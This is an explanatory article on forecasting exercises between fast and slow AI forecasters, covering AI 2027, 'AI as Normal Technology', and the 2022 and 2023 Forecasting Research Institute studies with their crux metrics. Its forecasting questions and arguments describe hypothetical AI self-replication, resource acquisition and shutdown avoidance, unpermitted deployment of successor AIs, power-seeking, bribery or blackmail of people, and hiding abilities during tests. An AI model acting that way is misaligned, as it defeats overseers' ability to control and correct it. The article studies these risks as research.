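# Structured debates and forecasting exercises between fast and slow AI forecasters

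## The two camps and the three things they might disagree about

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform research and the economy. Fast forecasters expect this within roughly ten years, usually because they expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. Slow forecasters expect the effects to unfold over several decades, because reliability, real-world learning and adoption all take time. Since 2022, several organisations have brought the two camps together in structured exercises, from forecasting tournaments to a jointly written essay, to find out exactly where they disagree and whether any evidence could narrow the disagreement.

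The two camps' best-known statements of their views came out twelve days apart in April 2025, by coincidence, and remain the easiest introduction to the dispute.

### Two causal chains

On 3 April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its best models for AI research before anything else. By March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By August it has a system that can do all the mental work of AI research at least as well as the best human. By December it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI R&D automation drives the story, meaning the use of AI to improve AI,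 up to the point where humans are not needed for it.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors quantify this feedback with what they call the progress multiplier. If one week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Algorithmic progress here means better methods for turning computing power into performance, and excludes gains from buying more chips.

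Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, derive the schedule by first estimating how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional chips. Their median estimates are 4 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already is one), then 19 years to an AI researcher vastly better than any human, then 95 years to superintelligence. They then run a simulation in which the multiplier climbs from 5 at the first milestone to 25, 250 and finally 2,000, so that more than a century of human work takes about one year. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

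This forecast accounts for the limits that experiments put on progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster, because researchers must wait for experiments to run and then work out what the results mean. In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that thinks about 50 times faster than a person. The copies speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 50, because the company lacks the computing power to test all their ideas.

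The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but not more likely than not. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters they consulted arrived at 2033. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland later said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. A person can therefore reject the dates in *AI 2027* and still hold the fast forecast.

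The other text is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, because an advance in AI has to pass through several stages before it changes much outside a laboratory, and each stage moves at its own pace.

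The first stage is invention, which produces new methods such as large language models. Innovation then turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals start to use the products, and in adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. In a World Bank conference talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said that every stage has speed limits. Researchers herd into the same few ideas. Capable products turn out to be unreliable. Users need time to learn, and organisations need longer. He compared this to the electrification of factories, which required new ways of organising the work. He also cited estimates that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

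Narayanan argues that slow adoption also holds back the earlier stage, invention, because AI has already learned what it can from internet text and must now learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

Almost all of the chain in *AI 2027* up to superintelligence runs inside one company, which can adopt its own models the day it finishes them, while Narayanan and Kapoor's chain runs through hospitals, law firms and government offices. Both could be right for some years. Even in the fast scenario, the US Department of Defense is slow to integrate OpenBrain's models because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. The two views disagree about what happens next, when a very capable AI inside a laboratory meets the limits outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that better technical design cannot remove those limits,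 so the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

### What a structured exercise adds

These two texts are hard to score against each other because Kokotajlo and his colleagues attach probability distributions to dated milestones, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and decline to quantify it. So each side can go on for years citing the evidence that suits it.

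A structured exercise takes away some of that freedom. Participants have to agree on questions, so someone must replace a phrase like "transform the economy" with a test and a date. They have to state probabilities, such as 15% or 60%, instead of saying "this could well happen." In the better exercises, they also look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on the larger dispute.

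Good cruxes are hard to find. If two people with consistent forecasts agree on how likely a result is, they cannot expect it, on average, to bring them closer, whatever their numbers are. Suppose a fast forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will transform research by 2035, and a slow one gives 10%. As a test, they choose whether an AI will have run a laboratory for six months without human direction by 2028, and both give that a 50% chance. The fast forecaster would move to 85% after a yes and 55% after a no, while the slow one would move to 18% or 2%. The answer would change both forecasts, but the gap between them, now 60 points, would be 67 points after a yes and 53 after a no, which averages to 60.

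Suppose instead that the fast forecaster puts the chance of a yes at 90% and the slow one puts it at 10%, and that either would update a lot if surprised. A yes would move the fast forecaster to 74% and the slow one to 46%, while a no would move them to 34% and 6%. The gap falls to 28 points either way. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call a question like this a convergent crux, and they call a question divergent if its answer is expected to leave two people further apart than before. The conditions for a convergent crux are demanding, because the participants must already expect different things in the near term and both be willing to change their forecasts in response to what they see.

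Organisers have looked for such questions using several formats. In a tournament, many people forecast the same list of questions and earn rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In an adversarial collaboration, a smaller group of people who disagree work together more intensively, usually with a neutral moderator, to find what evidence would shift each person's view. The institute ran one with 22 participants over eight weeks in 2023.

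In a conditional survey, respondents estimate the probability of an outcome, assuming some other event has happened. For example, an organiser might ask how fast the economy would grow if AI could already do most research. This separates beliefs about what AI will be able to do from beliefs about what would follow, but respondents never have to respond to each other's arguments.

Narayanan and Kapoor counted eight to ten moderated conversations in the year before September 2025. They preferred these to written rebuttals, partly because speakers can edit a private conversation before publishing it, which makes it easier to ask stupid questions. A closed workshop gives people even more room to concede a point, but outsiders learn only what the participants choose to release. A joint statement, such as the essay that members of both camps published in 2025, records what the signatories agree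 on, though people can agree on a sentence even when their probabilities are very different. Tournaments, adversarial collaborations and surveys produce numbers that someone can check later, while the other formats are better at bringing out the reasons behind people's views.

### Three kinds of crux

Most of the cruxes about speed concern AI's autonomy, the need for experiments, or institutions. Developing a new medicine offers an example of each.

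An autonomy crux is about whether AI can carry out long, open-ended work without human direction. For example, an AI running a research programme alone would have to choose a disease and an approach, notice after four months that the approach is failing, and decide what to try instead. A system that only does the tasks a scientist sets it, however well, falls short of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland are uncertain about the step from coder to researcher for a similar reason. It is easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether research advanced the field, and they give a 30% chance that closing the gap will take new science rather than more engineering.

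An experiment crux is about whether progress must wait for trials, real-world data or computing power, however capable the AI is. An AI might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a simple example in which science consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If the two steps took equal time and AI made summarising instantaneous, science would go twice as fast, but further improvements in summarising would add nothing because people would still have to pipette.

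An institution crux is about whether firms, regulators and other organisations limit how fast people adopt AI and feel its effects. In the drug example, the drug has passed its trial but a regulator still has to approve it. AI products can face the same wait. In May 2026 Bayesian Health became the first company to win clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Years of validation studies and hospital use preceded the clearance, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). But many other AI tools for detecting sepsis had reached hospitals without any such review, as general decision-support software, so it is unclear how much the regulator slowed adoption.

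The three disagreements are hard to keep separate. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who thinks a very rapid transition is quite possible, discuss an AI agent that books travel. Narayanan argues that such an agent must learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can improve. This looks like an experiment crux, but part of the delay comes from people who do not want the system tested on them while its bugs are worked out, which is an institutional crux. Cotra then asks what would follow if skills that an AI learned from games, code and simulations carried over to messier work. Narayanan agrees that this would be strong evidence against the speed limit. An AI that generalised so well would be more autonomous, need less trial and error in the world, and give its first customers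 less to fear.

The same confusion arises in drug development. An AI good enough to direct a research programme might pick better candidates and so waste fewer trials, but the regulator decides how much trial evidence is enough. A forecaster who calls trials the bottleneck may mean either that no AI will ever predict a drug's effects well enough to skip them, or that the regulator would insist on them anyway. Different evidence would overturn each of these beliefs.

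The word "sceptic" changes meaning between exercises, because some asked about speed and others about catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics were people who doubted that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin civilisation by 2100. Their median probability for that was 0.12%, against 20% in the concerned group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the arrival by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, the sceptics gave a median of 90% and the concerned group 88%. Because 2100 is so far off, someone who expects slow progress could also give that answer, so it doesn't show that the sceptics were fast forecasters. It does show that a person's timeline can't be inferred from a low probability of catastrophe.

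Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow economic effects on barriers to adoption, and their case for safety largely on the claim that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals. They accept that a reader may believe either case without the other. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2030 may also think the resulting AI will be easy to control, and in a tournament about extinction that person would be grouped with the sceptics.

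## The 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration

The two earliest exercises were about whether AI would wipe out humanity or ruin civilisation by 2100, and only indirectly about how fast AI would advance. But participants who expected no catastrophe this century often gave slow AI progress as a reason, so both exercises involved the dispute between fast and slow forecasters. The later exercise also included a method for calculating how much the answer to a question should narrow a disagreement, which would work just as well for forecasts of economic growth.

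### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with questions on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments.

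The groups' final forecasts about AI differed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk on the list, but the gap was much larger for AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The two groups often agreed about the next few years. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts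 expected it in 2030. Scoring the early questions has not settled who was right about the later ones, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Some readers blamed the participants. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. The experts were a mixed group that included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

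### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with far fewer people and much more support. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for that forecast. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group was made up of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, and then searched more widely.

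The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The organisers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Before the discussions, the organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

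Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. Participants continued the debate on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 potential cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 short forecasting questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and chose four questions for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then used these two estimates and each participant's overall forecast to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

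### Small movements, mostly for other reasons

By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The sceptics showed no clear shift as a group. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change, and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

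Three of those six had changed their minds because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30% because a coordinated slowdown in AI research now looked more likely, while the others went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. A fourth went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that other human species had fared less badly alongside *Homo sapiens* than this participant had thought. The fifth went from 65% to 55% after coming to think it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone, and was the only one of the six to credit the project's discussions. The sixth gave no reason.

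Some of the sceptics' changes concerned consistency or the details of the question. One sceptic raised a forecast on realising that a collapse this century would count even if the last people died much later, then partly reversed the increase after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied that about 85% of the population had died. Another doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. A third had said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast later has a reason to raise it now, so this person multiplied theirs by ten.

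Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't often completely change participants' minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said the answer was complicated.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues looked at four possible explanations for the gap. The two sides might not have understood each other's arguments. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030. They might have agreed about 2030 but not about the decades and centuries after it. Or they might have had deeper differences, such as over what counts as good evidence, that would also show up on topics other than AI.

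Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. Both groups gave the same arguments for the sceptics' side: many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, killing everyone is hard, and theory deserves little weight without real examples. The sceptics described the concerned group's case about as well, citing how quickly AI had progressed, how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem), and the incentives that push developers to be careless. They also argued that a small chance of something so terrible justifies caution, a point the concerned group seldom made.

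Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were also satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, though three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list someone's arguments accurately without seeing why that person finds them convincing. The researchers accept that this deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

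### How to measure a crux

To find out whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the organisers used two measures of how good each crux was.

Value of information is how much a person expects an answer to change their own forecast. A question scores well if the answer could move the forecast a long way and the person isn't already nearly sure what the answer will be. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, to count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. So they measured the distance from an old probability q to a new probability p with a logarithmic formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

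distance = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The distance between p and q is how much a forecaster's logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, should improve on average from using p instead of q, if p is the right probability. The value of information is the distance after a yes multiplied by the chance of a yes, plus the distance after a no multiplied by the chance of a no.

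Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance. If the event happens, the participant's forecast will fall to 6.2%; otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. With base-10 logarithms, the distance from 25% to 6.2% is 0.0536 and the distance from 25% to 29.7% is 0.0025. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

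The best possible question would reveal for certain whether AI was going to cause a catastrophe. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, its answer would be worth about 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5% as much. The percentage is low because, although the event could cut a person's estimate of the risk by three-quarters, it probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the forecast moves by less than five points.

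This example represents a typical participant's best question. The median value of each person's most informative question was 5.3% of the oracle's in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. For an equivalent sceptic, the answer would move a 1% forecast to either 3.37% or 0.41%.

Value of discrimination is how much closer two people's forecasts should move once they learn the answer to a question. The distance between their forecasts is what the first person would gain in score by adopting the second's forecast if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's if the first is right. Value of discrimination is the current distance minus the distance expected after the answer is known. It is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one. The two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, so the expected distance is calculated using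 the geometric mean of their odds.

In the researchers' illustration, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, is coming, and gives a 60% chance of doom. Bob gives AGI and doom a 1% chance each, but would agree with Alice's 60% if AGI arrived. The distance between their doom forecasts is now 1.28, and would fall to zero if AGI came or rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. The compromise between their AGI forecasts is 50%, so learning whether AGI arrives should reduce their disagreement by about 40% on average. No question in the project came close to that reduction for a typical pair.

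### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. This question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting a ten-minute and a one-hour version together. The next best question came top for only seven pairs.

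Even so, it would remove only 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair. The pair are a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake, who gave a 0.20% chance of catastrophe, and a concerned participant called Yael, who gave 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
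| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise between 15% and 31.5% is about 22%. With that weight, the average of the two later gaps is 21.7 points, only one point less than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, which is the result of subtracting 5.35%, a share of the logarithmic distance, from the 22.7-point gap.)

The effect is so small because Blake's forecast barely moves, so nearly all of it depends on Yael, whose forecast would be 11 points higher after a yes than after a no. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two disagree about its answer. The compromise probability of a yes is about 9 percentage points below Yael's own estimate, so the expected narrowing is about 9% of 11 points, or one point. To close half the gap, the answer would have to move Yael's forecast far more, or the two would have to disagree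 far more about the answer.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. A finding of dangerous abilities would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic sees only a 1% chance of such a finding. Someone at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1%. Most of the expected narrowing therefore comes from evaluators finding no dangerous abilities. In that case the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to about 23%, and the two sides would still be far apart.

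These figures describe what people expect to learn, and the sceptics could learn more than they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the sceptics would learn on average if the concerned group's probabilities were right. Under that assumption, the median value of this question to the sceptics rises more than a hundredfold, and the question moves from eighth to second on their list.

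The participants also disagreed about what a finding would mean. Nine sceptics and eight concerned participants would become more worried, but three concerned participants would become less worried. One of the three would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system with these abilities would probably reveal them in a test only if it was on humanity's side. Others thought that a successful test would show that the evaluators were doing their job.

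### Which kinds of crux came out on top

The table below lists the five most informative questions for the sceptics and four for the concerned group, because the concerned group's top five included both versions of the METR question. It also lists the question with the second-highest value of discrimination. The percentages are each group's median probability that the event will happen by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Kind of crux | Concerned | Sceptics | Most informative to |
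|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Autonomy | 25% | 1% | Concerned |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | Autonomy | 30% | 5% | Sceptics |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | Autonomy | 2% | 0.3% | Sceptics |
| The computing power needed for a top score on a major benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | Experiment | 15% | 2% | Neither, but convergent |
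| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | Institution | 25% | 15% | Sceptics |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | None | 20% | 3% | Concerned |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | None | 30% | 5% | Sceptics |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | None | 5% | 5% | Concerned |
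| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | None | 40% | 20% | Sceptics |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | None | 11.5% | 2% | Concerned |

Half of these questions fit none of the three kinds of crux about speed, because they are about whether people can control AI, whether anything could kill everyone, or whose judgement to trust. The autonomy questions come closest to the dispute between fast and slow forecasters, but even they cover only a narrow, dangerous kind of autonomy. A model that can rent servers and avoid being shut down may still be unable to run a research programme.

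The experiment question about computing power is also only a partial fit. Both groups thought such a sudden drop was very unlikely unless AI had learned to improve itself, so they would have taken it as evidence that progress did not have to wait for more chips. The institution question was about governments making AI safer, while slow forecasters mostly care about institutions delaying its use. One question was about a US requirement to test AI systems before release, which could plausibly both make AI safer and delay its use. The concerned group gave this requirement an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, but the answer would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe.

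The raw probabilities are more informative about speed than the rankings. In coding and mathematics, the sceptics were more optimistic about AI than the concerned group. They gave a 70% chance, against 65%, that an AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and a 20% chance, against 10%, that one would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. They were less optimistic about other tasks, giving a 5% chance, against 20%, that a robot run by AI would assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and a 19% chance, against 33%, that an AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters. They also gave a 2% chance, against 10%, that an AI would write a better AI programmer unprompted and then deploy it without permission. These were ten-minute guesses by a handful of people, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that the sceptics did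 not expect slow progress in every area.

Near-term economic growth was a surprisingly weak crux. One question was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. The answer had no informational value for the median person in each group. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and several pointed out that 4% would not be very unusual, since the US grew faster than that in the late 1990s. This result does not show that growth is a poor crux for the fast and slow forecasters, who disagree about growth itself.

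The two groups disagreed as much about transformative economic growth as about anything else. The organisers defined it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, and asked whether it would happen by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43%, with a range from 15% to 75%. The sceptics' median was 2% and their highest forecast was 11.2%, so the two groups' ranges did not overlap. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question in the project, with 8.9% of the oracle's value.

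Transformative growth was a divergent crux because participants disagreed about what it would show. Across both groups, ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. A concerned participant called Vincent would put the risk at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't, reasoning that economically useful AI and dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Stella, also in the concerned group, would put it at 1% if the growth happened and 19.8% if it didn't. She noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a yes would mean that people had managed to control very powerful systems.

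### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

Both groups were about 90% confident that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

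Rosenberg and colleagues reviewed the sceptics' written reasons and held three follow-up calls to find out what could take so long. The answers included all three kinds of crux about speed. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would lag behind software, or AI would run out of useful training data. Two of them said they would change their view of AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. Still others thought companies or governments might choose not to use powerful AI, or might find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a median 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

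The concerned participants answered some of these points. They argued that AI might not need robots if it could work through computers, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed, and that it would speed up its own development once it matched human researchers. But they partly accepted the sceptics' argument about institutions. At the end of the project, one of them said that the sceptics' most interesting point was how much delay might come from integrating AI into the economy, and another wrote that commercialising AI is much harder than building a laboratory demonstration.

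This part of the project bears most directly on speed but has the least measurement behind it. The organisers did not ask how much each of these reasons contributed to the 405-year gap. The wording may also account for some of it. If people routinely let trusted AI advisers make their decisions, participants might disagree about whether AI had displaced humans or humans were still in charge.

The groups agreed more about the very long run. The organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave at least one of these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The difference was in the timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that, while the sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (The sceptics' figures add up to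 more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

The disagreement about catastrophe was therefore only partly about dates. The concerned group still thought a bad outcome before 2100 was more than four times as likely as the sceptics did. The gap also did not depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

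### Differences that go beyond AI

The remaining explanation was that the two groups see the world differently. The sceptics tended to assume that big changes take a long time and that reality rarely follows anyone's theory. They thought extinction would require a long chain of events, each of which might fail to happen. The concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right, and compared the arrival of AI to that of humans, which had often been fatal to less intelligent species.

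A call between Blake and a concerned participant named Wesley shows how hard it was to get past this. Wesley compared humanity to a driver who is gradually losing control of a car, and the sceptics to someone who predicts no crash because there hasn't been one yet. Blake replied that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash within a particular tenth of a mile. Blake accepted that current safeguards did not look sufficient and might not improve in time, but still put the chance of catastrophe at only about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for the countless possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for humans. They ran out of time without finding a crux.

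The best numerical evidence for a difference in worldview is about whom the participants trusted. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic would not move. This made it the most divergent question in the project. In the median pair, the concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and to about 34% if they didn't, while the sceptic would stay practically at zero either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so they expected to end up further apart.

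Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply copying their peers. More likely, a person who hears that a trusted colleague has changed their mind assumes there was a good reason. It is less clear that the distrust between the groups goes beyond AI. A sceptic might respect alignment researchers' reasoning on most subjects but think they are wrong about AI, and the project had no questions on other subjects to test this.

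### The sample and the wording

The organisers picked people for their disagreement, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how opinion divides in general. The concerned group's median of 25% was far above the tournament experts' 12% for AI catastrophe, although the two questions were not identical. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, whose records come mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, while the concerned group consisted of specialists and researchers with an interest in AI. A preference for historical base rates over theory might therefore be more typical of superforecasters than of sceptics in general.

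Many of the rankings are fragile because each side had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues tested them by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The rankings of the concerned group's top two questions, on transformative growth and on alignment researchers, were robust. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws, but the order of most of the rest was largely due to chance.

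The wording of the questions caused problems throughout. A panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether anyone had solved the alignment problem, so the sceptics had little reason to care about the verdict. In the METR question, avoiding shutdown could mean either paying several cloud companies to run spare copies of a model or breaking into a secure data centre, which is much harder. Blake gave one of the sceptics' higher estimates on this question, but would have given a far lower one if it had required a model to do these things unprompted in the real world.

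Conditional forecasts like these may be unreliable. One question was about two AI disasters in a row, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median chance of an existential catastrophe, if the disasters happened, was 37%. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but during the same eight weeks, three of them lowered their forecasts because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, one of them by half.

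## Surveys that separate what AI can do from what follows

Some of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration doubted that AI would become powerful soon, and others doubted that people would use it widely, but nobody measured how much each doubt mattered. Conditional surveys ask about capability and its consequences separately, and the answers combine into one forecast:

chance of outcome = (chance of capability × chance of outcome with it) + (chance of no capability × chance of outcome without it)

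Suppose a fast forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all scientific research by 2035. The forecaster sees a 60% chance of an economic boom if that happens and no chance otherwise, which makes 48% overall. Anna, a slow forecaster, also thinks a boom would be 60% likely with such AI, but she gives it only a 10% chance of arriving. Ben, another slow forecaster, gives it an 80% chance of arriving but thinks a boom would follow only 7.5% of the time. Anna and Ben both end up at 6%. Impressive new models could change Anna's mind but would have little effect on Ben, who would need to see hospitals and factories changing quickly.

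Anna's doubts are mostly about autonomy, and Ben's are mostly about experiments and institutions. These doubts don't fit exactly into the split between what AI can do and what follows, because anyone who thinks AI must learn by doing real work, as Narayanan does, will also expect slow experiments to hold back the capability itself.

### Would automated research speed up AI progress?

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 10 superforecasters and 8 people they called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. METR wanted to test two steps in the fast forecasters' argument, namely whether AI that matched top human researchers would make AI progress at least three times faster, and whether such an acceleration would have extreme effects on society.

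The organisers needed a unit of progress to ask about a threefold acceleration, and they chose effective compute, which combines more computing power and better algorithms in one figure. The increase in effective compute between an older model and a newer, better one is the factor by which developers would have had to multiply the older model's computing power to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, the increase is fourfold. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra had used the same idea in her 2020 report on AI timelines to convert expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in computing power.

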